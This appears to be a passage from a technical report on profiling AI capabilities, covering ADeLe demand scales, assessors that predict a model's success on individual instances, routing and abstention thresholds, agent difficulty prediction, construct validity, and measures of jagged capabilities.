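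Before using the method on real systems, Prunty and colleagues tested it on 20 synthetic agents whose capability levels they had chosen at random. They simulated each agent's answers, estimated its profile from them and compared the estimates with the true levels. They set τ to 1 because that value gave the best result for the worst-recovered capability. With this setting, the correlation between estimated and true levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across eight capabilities.

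The test also exposed a problem with α. Raising every capability by one and lowering α by one leaves all the predictions unchanged. When each agent had its own α, the method recovered relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92) but not the overall level (0.12). Using one α for all agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98, but it also made each system's overall level depend on the other systems in the analysis, because adding a new one could shift the shared α.

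As Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, they used the same model to generate the synthetic answers and to analyse them. The test therefore shows that the method works if its assumptions are true, but not that real systems combine their capabilities as the model assumes.

### Six systems and their strengths

For the real systems, Prunty and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities of their own, chosen for ordinary work rather than specialist skills. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every instance, and the team averaged their ratings. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the team dropped both capabilities. It then merged the remaining 16 into eight groups because many of them nearly always appeared together. The final battery had 19,535 instances from 22 benchmarks.

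The six systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. These are the averages across all six:

| Capability | Share of instances that require it | Accuracy on those instances | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and concepts) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 |
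| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish language from information integration here, because every instance requires both and the accuracy for the two is therefore identical. The model separates them based on how success changes as each demand rises.

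The six profiles have similar shapes, with larger differences between capabilities than between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have the highest overall levels, at 3.70 and 3.38, while the other four are between about 2.6 and 2.9. The two leaders differ little from the rest in knowledge and language. Their advantage is mainly in integrating information and planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 4.25 for action planning, and Gemini 3 Flash, the next best, reaches 2.37. Three of the four lower systems are small or older OpenAI models, so this isn't a fair comparison between the two companies. Gemini 3 Flash also helped rate the instances.

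The extreme levels should be read with caution. The synthetic agents' levels came from a distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 95% of them lay between 1.4 and 4.6. Three of the eight averages in the table fall outside that range, where the recovery test is weak evidence that they are accurate. The model also separates the three weakest capabilities poorly from others, because the errors in their estimates are strongly correlated. The broad contrast between knowledge and planning is more believable than the exact figure for object permanence.

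### Matching profiles to jobs

To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six fields, from warehouse work to programming, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Respondents chose the five most important activities in their jobs from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by choosing the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

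The points become weights *w*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1, and a system's suitability for an activity is the weighted average of its levels:

$$\log S=\sum_k w_k c_k$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, with scores from about 4.1 to 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four systems scored between 1.7 and 3.4. The order hardly changed across activities because employees gave most of their points to the same few capabilities, including planning, memory and language. The main exceptions were social activities. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was the best of the lower four at building rapport.

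These results only weakly support using profiles to choose between systems, since an overall average would also have put Gemini 3.1 Pro first. Profiles may be more useful for choosing between tasks. The team multiplied each activity's suitability by how important employees considered it, and found that research, administration and data analysis were the most promising uses for AI.

Even for that purpose, the score is seriously limited because it measures how important a capability is, not how much of it a task demands. For an activity that depends equally on language and planning, a system with levels of 5 and 1 gets a suitability of 3, the same as a system with levels of 3 and 3. If the work needs at least level 3 in both, the first system will usually fail. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe the scores as a way to decide what to pilot, not as probabilities of success. Rating real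 work tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmarks would solve this, but few workplaces have a suitable collection of tasks.

### Several demands at once

The filter in ADeLe excludes instances on which another demand is higher, but other demands can still cause a failure. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question rated 4 for formal sciences and 3 for natural sciences. A system with a level of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail it because it knows too little natural science. ADeLe nevertheless counts the failure against the system's formal sciences and excludes the question from the natural-science curve, where the failure should count.

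Ties cause a similar error. A question rated 5 only for logic counts the same as one rated 5 on all 18 scales, though the second should be much harder. Suppose a question needs two capabilities at level 5, and a system has an independent 60% chance of meeting each demand. It will succeed only 36% of the time, and its estimated levels for both capabilities will be too low.

Strengths can also replace the capability that a question is supposed to test. The post describes a question that asks a model to work out the distance between two villages from several documents. A model that already knows the distance can answer without the attention and quantitative reasoning that the question seems to require. Measurement layouts handle uneven demands better because they use every instance and let margins combine. They still apply one rule to all instances, although a strength may compensate for a weakness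 on some questions and not on others.

### Thin data and levels above 5

Some demand levels have very few instances. For mind modelling and social cognition, the ADeLe Team's counts add up to 343 instances, with 138 and 139 at two levels and 53 and 13 at the other two. A success rate of 50% on 13 instances has a margin of error of about 27 points. Since levels with fewer than 100 instances also get less weight in the fit, the curve depends mostly on two points. A curve with two parameters can pass through any two points where success falls as demand rises, so the good fit doesn't confirm that the curve has the right shape. Zhou and colleagues also urge caution about the finding that reasoning models are better at social cognition.

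The strongest systems have a different problem. If a system still succeeds more than half the time at level 5, its curve crosses 50% beyond the data. Suppose it gets 90% right at level 4 and 85% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about level 8.7. If its score at level 5 were 80%, the curve would reach 50% at about level 6.7. A difference of 5 percentage points, which could easily come from chance or a few wrong answer keys, moves the estimated level by about two.

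A reported level of 7 is therefore good evidence that a system is above 5, but poor evidence that it is better than a system at 6. The open-ended scales allow harder instances, but until someone adds them, profiles will be least precise for the most capable systems. Prunty and colleagues have the same problem with semantic memory, where the average level is 5.59 but no instance has a demand of 5 on any of their merged capabilities.

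### Tools and agents

Both methods have so far profiled language models answering text questions on their own, but companies increasingly use these models as agents with tools and external memory. Prunty and colleagues point out that software that tracks background events could make up for a model's weak object permanence. A profile of the base model might then understate the complete system's capabilities.

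Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on how well results for a model carry over to an agent. They gave the 15 services customer-service tasks for a bank and scored seven aspects of their behaviour, such as choosing actions and recovering from errors. They then used the benchmark profiles to predict those scores, leaving out one developer's family of models at a time. The predictions were better than using the average for all seven aspects, but left much of the variation in scores unexplained. Claude services tended to do better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse.

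Their profiles consist of benchmark scores, and 15 services is a small sample, so this doesn't show how well ADeLe levels would do. It does suggest that profiling a model is no substitute for testing the agent built on it. Evaluators could use either method on the whole agent if the battery includes tasks that need tools and many steps.

### Whether a level measures what its name says

Labeling a score "logical reasoning" encourages people to assume that a system with a high score will reason well elsewhere, as a person would. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers must justify such labels by stating and testing a theory of how the capability relates to others.

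Freiesleben considers three accounts of validity. The first requires the capability to exist inside the system and cause its scores, which is hard to show for a language model. In the second, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular use of the score, but this doesn't help much in defining "reasoning". Freiesleben prefers the third, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. It defines a capability by its place in a nomological network, a set of expected relations among capabilities and the tasks that measure them.

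Researchers would first write down the network of correlations they expect between abilities. For reasoning, a theory of human abilities suggests a positive correlation with working memory and none with emotional intelligence. They would then build several tests for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that tests of the same thing agree. Finally, they would compare the correlations across many models with those the theory predicts. A mismatch could mean the tests are bad or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because methods for designing AI benchmarks are still immature.

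ADeLe meets part of this standard. It defines each demand in a rubric, and success falls as the demand rises on nearly every scale. But this doesn't show that 18 separate capabilities lie behind the 18 levels. For example, reasoning models score higher on mind modelling, which might mean that long reasoning helps them understand other minds, or that the questions are partly logic puzzles about who saw what. A nomological network would have to include advance predictions of which other tests should improve under each explanation.

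Checking that scores for unrelated capabilities don't correlate will be difficult with AI models, because scores on almost all benchmarks rise together. Reasoning and emotional intelligence would probably correlate across models even if both tests were excellent. Changing one model and seeing which levels move might be more informative. For example, if a developer trained a model further on only chemistry facts, its natural-science level should rise without a rise in its spatial-reasoning level.

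Zhou and colleagues defend their scales mainly by showing that the demand ratings help predict success on new tasks. This is useful evidence, but the 18 ratings could predict well even if some of them measured something other than the ability they are named after. That may not matter to a company that only wants to know whether a system will answer a given question correctly, but it matters more to someone who reads "level 6 in social cognition" and decides to let the system deal with distressed customers.

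## Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how a capability profile can predict a result. A system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four capabilities, and a new task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the task demands level 4 of the second capability and the system has only level 2. This gap also explains the failure and suggests that the system might pass a version of the task that demanded less of that capability.

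### Turning levels into a probability

Few real cases are this clear, because a system's levels are often close to the demands and there are 18 comparisons to combine. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues try a simple formula. It takes the difference between the system's level *a*<sub>i</sub> and the demand *d*<sub>i</sub> on each scale and converts it into a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}$$

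The formula then averages these probabilities, along with a value for how easy the instance is to guess. In the example, the differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Leaving guessing aside, the prediction depends heavily on how they are combined:

| Rule | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 67% |
| Generalised mean with exponent 0.25 (the best of the three that the team tried) | 57% |
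| Geometric mean | 52% |
| Lowest value | 12% |
| Product | 7% |

All three averages give the system a better than even chance on a task it should fail. The product is right in this case, but it would give only a 10% chance to a system that exceeds all 18 demands by two levels. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a model to learn from data how the demands combine.

### Assessors

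An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a given system will succeed on a given instance. It is trained on the system's instance-level results, where each row describes one instance and records whether the system got it right. For a new instance, the assessor returns a probability of success, such as 0.83.

In ADeLe, the description consists of the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability percentage. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might group the training instances by whether their logical reasoning rating is above 3, then by whether the question is multiple choice, and predict the system's success rate on the group that matches the new instance. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, once someone has rated the instances and run the system on them.

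An assessor makes its prediction before the system answers, whereas many other methods ask the system how confident it is or run it several times to see whether its answers agree. In *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out that predicting in advance avoids running queries that will fail and prevents the system from influencing the prediction with a persuasive wrong answer. People are a poor substitute for an assessor. In one study the paper cites, they were only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right.

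### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually judge an assessor by two measures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an assessor gave 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three instances that the system passed, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it failed. The success has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

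A perfect ranking scores 1, and random predictions score 0.5 on average. Using a system's average score as the prediction for every instance also gives 0.5, because every pair is then a tie. The average therefore doesn't help decide which instances to trust the system with.

The second measure is calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual success rates. The evaluator sorts the instances into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of instances *n*<sub>b</sub> in each bin:

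$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{actual rate}_b-\text{mean prediction}_b\right|$$

If 200 instances have an average prediction of 90% and the system passes 84% of them, the gap is 6 points. If another 100 have an average prediction of 40% and the system passes 43%, the gap is 3 points. The calibration error is then 5 points, or 0.05.

An assessor can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving a well-calibrated assessor's predictions leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes it poorly calibrated. Predicting the average success rate for every instance gives perfect calibration on instances similar to those averaged, but doesn't separate likely successes from likely failures.

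### The ADeLe experiment

Zhou and colleagues trained assessors for each of their 15 language models on the 16,108 instances in the ADeLe battery. They compared assessors that use the demand ratings with two methods that use only the text of the question. One averages word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning) and feeds the result to a random forest. The other fine-tunes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict success, which took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each model assessed.

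They ran three tests. In the first, they split the instances at random into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted the tenth, so the training data included similar questions from the same tasks. The other two were out-of-distribution: they withheld whole tasks in one and whole benchmarks in the other. The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones:

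| Test | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| Withheld tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| Withheld benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

These figures come from the preprint. The *Nature* supplement gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand ratings, with calibration errors of 0.024 and 0.038 on the two withheld tests, so the revision changed almost nothing. (Two table captions in the supplement swap the names of the withheld tests.)

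On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks instances as well as the demand ratings do, but its probabilities are less accurate. The ratings have a clearer advantage on new material, probably because the text-based methods learn cues specific to the training benchmarks, such as typical phrasing, while a demand for logical reasoning can mean much the same in any benchmark.

The assessor predicts reasoning models less well than the average of 0.747 suggests. On withheld benchmarks, the six reasoning models average 0.70 and the nine models without long reasoning average 0.77, when each model counts equally. For o1, the strongest of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to gaps in the battery, which has only 20 benchmarks, often with quite different demands, and few instances hard enough for the best models.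 Since the leading models now reason at length, 0.70 is probably a better guide than 0.75 to how well this assessor would predict their success on new tasks.

### Recognising the benchmark

An assessor can get a good AUROC without distinguishing between the questions within a benchmark. Suppose a system gets 90% right on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size. An assessor that predicts the benchmark's average for every question will have an AUROC of 0.74. The ADeLe battery mixes 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty, so some of the 0.84 on familiar tasks must come from telling the benchmarks apart.

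PredictaBoard's main test has less of this problem because it uses only MMLU-Pro. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with each of 12 simple assessors based on the question's text, for a total of 492 pairs. Most of these assessors were little better than chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. These results suggest that predicting success within one benchmark is much harder than predicting it across a mixture, although they are not directly comparable with ADeLe's because the assessors did not use demand ratings.

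The word embeddings' score of 0.480 on withheld benchmarks also needs careful interpretation, because the test procedure itself can produce a score below 0.5. Suppose a system gets 90%, 60% and 30% on three equally large benchmarks. An assessor that predicts success on each withheld benchmark from the average of the other two will give 45%, 60% and 75%. Pooling these predictions gives an AUROC of 0.22. An assessor with no useful information can therefore score well below chance, and some of the ratings' lead over embeddings may come from this effect.

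Computing AUROC separately within each withheld benchmark would solve both problems. It would also be closer to what most users need. A law firm, for example, wants to know which of its legal questions a system will get wrong, rather than whether legal questions are harder than arithmetic questions.

### Which ratings carry the information

Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with fewer inputs:

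| Inputs to the assessor | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

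The full set's lead over a single difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on withheld benchmarks. On the withheld benchmarks, six inputs do nearly as well as all 19, though the team chose those six after analysing the whole battery, which gives them a slight advantage. The most useful input was calibrating knowns and unknowns, followed by unguessability. A full profile may still be useful as an explanation, but these results don't show that someone who only wants predictions for new benchmarks needs 18 scales.

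The formula based on differences between levels and demands reached 0.757 with its best exponent, similar to the trained assessor's result on withheld benchmarks. However, the formula was not tested on new tasks, because its capability levels came from the same battery it was tested on. Its calibration error was also much larger than the assessor's, at 0.106.

An assessor of this kind needs thousands of scored answers from the system whose results it predicts. Training a single assessor on all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input, did not improve the predictions, and the name is no help in predicting the results of a model that was not in the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe training one assessor on many models' results, so that a new model has to answer only a small set of instances. This saves money, but the predictions then depend on how closely the new model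 resembles the older ones.

### Adding propensities

A system may be capable of a task but fail it because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* calls such tendencies propensities. More of a capability should never hurt, but too much or too little of a propensity can. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500.

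The paper therefore gives each instance an ideal band, with a lower limit *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit *b*<sub>u</sub>, and multiplies two logistic curves:

$$P(\text{success})=A\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_l)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u-\theta)}}$$

Here θ is the system's propensity, *a* sets how steeply success falls outside the band, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 100% in the middle. The paper also makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. In the gambling example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With this adjustment and a basic slope of 1, the predicted success rate is 100% for a system at −1, 54% for one at 1 and 4% for one at 3.

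To test whether propensities improve predictions, the researchers used 360 questions about short texts, which contained the answers to only half of the questions. They instructed models to be too hesitant, neutral or overconfident, and had GPT-4.1 rate how each question depended on a model's tendency to say more than it knows. Across nine models, adding this rating to the 18 capability demands raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.70 for hesitant models and from 0.67 to 0.69 for neutral and overconfident ones.

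That test favoured propensities, because the researchers had chosen questions on which overconfidence should matter and had deliberately changed the models' behaviour. So they also tested 12 models on six ordinary benchmarks from the ADeLe battery, with ratings for three propensities. The average gain was a statistically insignificant 0.0015 on familiar benchmarks and 0.019 on withheld benchmarks, where ten of the 12 models improved (p = 0.007).

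The second gain may be real, but it is small, and the p-value probably makes it look more certain than it is because all 12 models answered the same questions and so are not independent evidence. The gain could also come from the extra ratings capturing some ordinary difficulty that the capability ratings missed. Adding three ratings of something irrelevant to behaviour would be a useful control.

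### Predictions for agents

Agents' results are harder to predict because they also depend on the scaffold and the environment. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied four benchmarks of coding agents. They extended the one-parameter form of item response theory by splitting an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{scaffold}}-\beta_{\text{task}})}}$$

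A model rated 1 with a scaffold rated 0.5 has a 62% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1. With a scaffold rated −0.5, the chance falls to 38%. The method can predict results for a new combination of model and scaffold if the data already include each of them in other combinations. For a new task, it estimates the difficulty from the task description, the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. These predictions significantly beat simple baselines, such as each agent's average success rate. They are most useful to benchmark designers, because the method needs a reference solution, which someone with a new bug to fix doesn't yet have.

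Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's ability also assumes that a better scaffold is better for every model. The CORE-Bench results collected by Batzner and colleagues contradict this. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.1 did worse, so one fixed ability score for each scaffold cannot reproduce both results.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, ran a broader and stricter test, with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents, some of them released in 2026. They show that AUROC can be misleading when an evaluator pools results from many agents. Assigning the same difficulty to every task gave an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty gave 0.806, although that method can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

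They therefore put all the benchmarks on a common scale and measured how well the predictions ranked tasks by actual difficulty. The inputs included the length of the task description, its embedding, and how uncertain small language models were about each next word in a written analysis of the task. The rank correlation was 0.399 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when it did not. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, the predictions ordered about 64% and 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. That accuracy could help a designer choose among candidate tasks, but it is too low for a company to predict whether an agent will complete a particular job.

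The method's mistakes can still be informative. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a faulty grader, and one that turns out much easier may be familiar from training.

Capability profiles have had mixed results with agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used measurement layouts to predict agents' scores in social situations with partly conflicting interests. For some agents, every version of the method did worse than predicting the agent's average score. The researchers presented profiles only for agents for which the method explained at least 35% of the variance in scores, so those profiles come from the cases where it worked best. *PACE* (2026) has the less ambitious aim of finding cheap questions that need no tools and whose results can stand in for a costly agent benchmark.

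None of these agent studies repeats the ADeLe experiment, and no independent team seems to have published a replication of its test on withheld benchmarks. The ADeLe, PredictaBoard and propensity papers share several authors. Bean and colleagues used ADeLe's scales in Scales++, but to estimate scores on whole benchmarks, where errors on individual instances partly cancel out.

### Choosing a model and declining a query

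A company with several models can use assessors to choose one for each query, which is called routing. The invented systems A and B from the start of this report each score 70%, but a router that sent the six easy instances to A and the four hard ones to B would get all ten right. The choice can also take cost into account. Suppose one model has a predicted 80% chance of success and costs 1 cent per query, and another has a 90% chance and costs 10 cents. The second costs 9 cents more and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so it is worth using if a right answer is worth more than 90 cents. Many routers learn directly which model to choose, without predicting each model's chance of success.

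An assessor can also decide when no model should answer. Suppose a support service receives 1,000 queries, and a well-calibrated assessor sorts them into four groups:

| Predicted success | Queries | Expected errors | Error rate if the system answers this group and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |
| 85% | 300 | 45 | 8.1% |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 15.2% |
| 30% | 100 | 70 | 20.7% |

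If the service tolerates a 10% error rate, the system can answer the first two groups, or 70% of the queries. At 5%, it can answer only 40%. PredictaBoard uses this share to rank pairs of a model and an assessor, because judging the assessor alone would reward a model that always fails and is therefore perfectly predictable.

An operator can instead set the threshold from costs. If a wrong answer costs $40 and passing a query to a person costs $8, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 8/40, or 20%. It then answers 700 queries and gets 57 wrong, at a cost of $2,280, and people handle the other 300 for $2,400. The total is $4,680, compared with $8,280 if the system answers everything and $8,000 if people answer everything. This assumes that people make no mistakes and that running the system costs almost nothing.

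The saving depends on calibration near the threshold. Suppose the system's success rate on the second group is 75%, not the predicted 85%. People should then handle that group, and letting the system answer it wastes $600. Yet if the other groups are perfectly calibrated, the overall calibration error is only 0.03, slightly less than ADeLe's on withheld benchmarks. A company should therefore use its own queries to test calibration near a threshold before setting it.

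The assessors in PredictaBoard were not yet reliable enough for strict error thresholds. Even for the best pairs, the share of MMLU-Pro questions that the system could answer fell sharply when the tolerated error rate went from 20% to 10%. At tolerances below 5%, it was close to zero for every assessor. When the team trained assessors on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BBH, the shares were also lower and different pairs performed best, so a company could not have relied on the best pair from one benchmark for the other.

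### Where predictions fail

Assessors are least reliable for demands outside the range of their training data. A random forest can't extrapolate, because each tree returns a success rate calculated from its training data. If a system passed 80% of the hardest instances in the battery, the assessor may predict about 80% for a far harder problem. Better modelling alone wouldn't solve this, because ADeLe's top rating is an open-ended 5+, which might apply to both those instances and the harder problem. New combinations of demands also make predictions less reliable, for example when the training data include hard logic and long texts but never both in one instance.

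Random grading errors limit how good any assessor can appear. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and the grader reverses 5% of its verdicts at random. An assessor that predicted exactly which answers were right would have an AUROC of only 0.91, because some recorded failures are really successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that imperfect grading and demand ratings make their assessor look worse than it is. That is true of random errors, but if the grader consistently rejects a certain format, an assessor can learn to predict those rejections and get a good AUROC for predicting the grader's mistakes.

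Some failures can't be predicted from a task's demands alone. Two phrasings of a question normally receive the same demand ratings, so an assessor that uses only those ratings can't predict that a system will answer just one of them correctly. Nor can it predict which attempts will succeed when a system samples its answers at random and is right only some of the time. In such cases a correct prediction would be a probability near 50%, which is accurate but does little to help someone decide whether to use the answer.

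An assessor can also become out of date when the system changes, because it is trained on results from one model version with particular instructions and tools. Adding a calculator or a search engine may remove a weakness that the assessor still predicts, and a new scaffold can introduce failures that were absent from the training data. After any such change, the company needs fresh results on a sample of instances to check the old predictions, and may have to retrain the assessor.

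## Detecting and measuring uneven capabilities

Researchers call a system's capabilities jagged when it does well on some tasks and fails on others that look similar or easier to people. The word covers three kinds of unevenness, and each shows up in a different form of reporting:

| Unevenness between | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A system knows far more than its planning ability would suggest | A capability profile |
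| Similar-looking tasks | An agent can check a training run but can't write the code that serves the model | A separate score for each task |
| Near-identical instances | A model answers a question but fails when someone rewords it | Results on every instance, linked to the original question |

Even a full set of scores can hide unevenness between instances if it doesn't show which items are rewordings of the same question. Suppose a test asks 100 questions in two wordings, and a model scores 70% on both versions. It may have answered the same 70 questions correctly in both wordings, or it may have answered 40 correctly in both and the other 60 correctly in only one.

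*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) lists other things the word "jaggedness" is used for, such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain tests, or longer reasoning lowering accuracy.

### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. Their study first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026). Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

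The experiment involved 758 consultants from the firm BCG. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. A summary, Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gives the results for two kinds of work:

- Some consultants developed a new product and planned its launch, in 18 subtasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.
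- Others solved a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

The researchers chose a business case that the AI would get wrong, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed in ordinary consulting work, but not how common they were. It also measured consultants using GPT-4, rather than GPT-4 alone, so the drop reflects both the model's mistakes and the consultants' readiness to accept them. An equally weak model that made more obvious mistakes might have done less harm. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

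### OpenAI's results by research task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", is a current example of reporting by task. It estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for OpenAI's researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

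The 79% and 25% cover a different period from the 46% and may include tasks of any length, so they are not components of it. Chance probably doesn't explain the 54-point gap between the 79% and the 25%, which would have a margin of error of about 26 points even with only 20 tasks of each kind. Length might explain some of the gap, if serving code usually takes longer to write than a training run takes to check. But in October, success was only 11 points lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the difference in length would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Breaking down the results by both length and type would separate the two effects.

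Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI warned that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement since March, and the same problem affects comparisons between types of task. If researchers hand over all their routine monitoring but only their most troublesome serving code, the measured gap between the two will exaggerate the difference in what agents can do. Testing agents on a random sample of each type of work would avoid this.

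Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the low figure as a weakness in "core software engineering". That description is broader than the evidence supports, because serving models is one specialised kind of programming and the same agents may do much better on other kinds.

### Why the spread of scores is a poor measure

The simplest measure of jaggedness is the standard deviation of a system's scores across tests, but this also depends on how hard each test is. Here are two invented systems:

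| | Law | Chemistry | Counting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| System Q | 70% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Each system's scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Some of this may arise because the counting test is harder than the other two. To remove differences in difficulty, an evaluator can subtract the system's average and the test's average from each score, then add back the overall average:

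$$r_{jt}=s_{jt}-\bar{s}_j-\bar{s}_t+\bar{s}$$

For P, this gives +10 for law, −10 for chemistry and 0 for counting. Q has the opposite values for law and chemistry. The standard deviation falls to about 8 points, and the remaining variation reflects each system's relative strengths. But, like factor analysis, the calculation hides any weakness that the systems share, and its values change when the evaluator adds other systems.

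The scoring scale can also create apparent jaggedness. Mathur and colleagues gave 155 open-ended science questions to 30 versions of 19 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Its score was the number of valid ideas. The stronger models' scores varied much more from question to question, which Mathur and colleagues interpret as jaggedness. However, counts without an upper limit usually spread out as their average rises. If every new idea had the same chance of ending the run, the standard deviation would roughly equal the mean. The scores of a model that averaged 35 ideas would then vary more than three times as much as those of a model that averaged 10, even if every question were equally easy for it.

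When scores are percentages, easy tests make a strong system's capabilities look more even than they are, because scores close to 100% on every test have little room to differ.

Another result from the same study is more convincing. Models' scores for scientific and general creativity correlated at 0.76, but OpenAI's models did relatively better on the general questions and Anthropic's on the scientific ones. A difference in difficulty between the two tests can't explain why the two companies' models differ in this way.

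### AI scores beside human scores

Comparing systems with people can reveal weaknesses that all AI systems share. In a July 2026 review, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, set AI results beside human ones:

| Test | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 87.7% (o3, 2024) | 65%, experts with or studying for PhDs |
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 80–85.5% (2025) | 20%, physicians without search engines or colleagues |
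| GAIA (questions that are simple for people) | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins, 2023) | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar visual puzzles) | Under 5% (2025) | 62% of attempts |
| Household tasks for robots | 12% (2026) | 100%, assumed |

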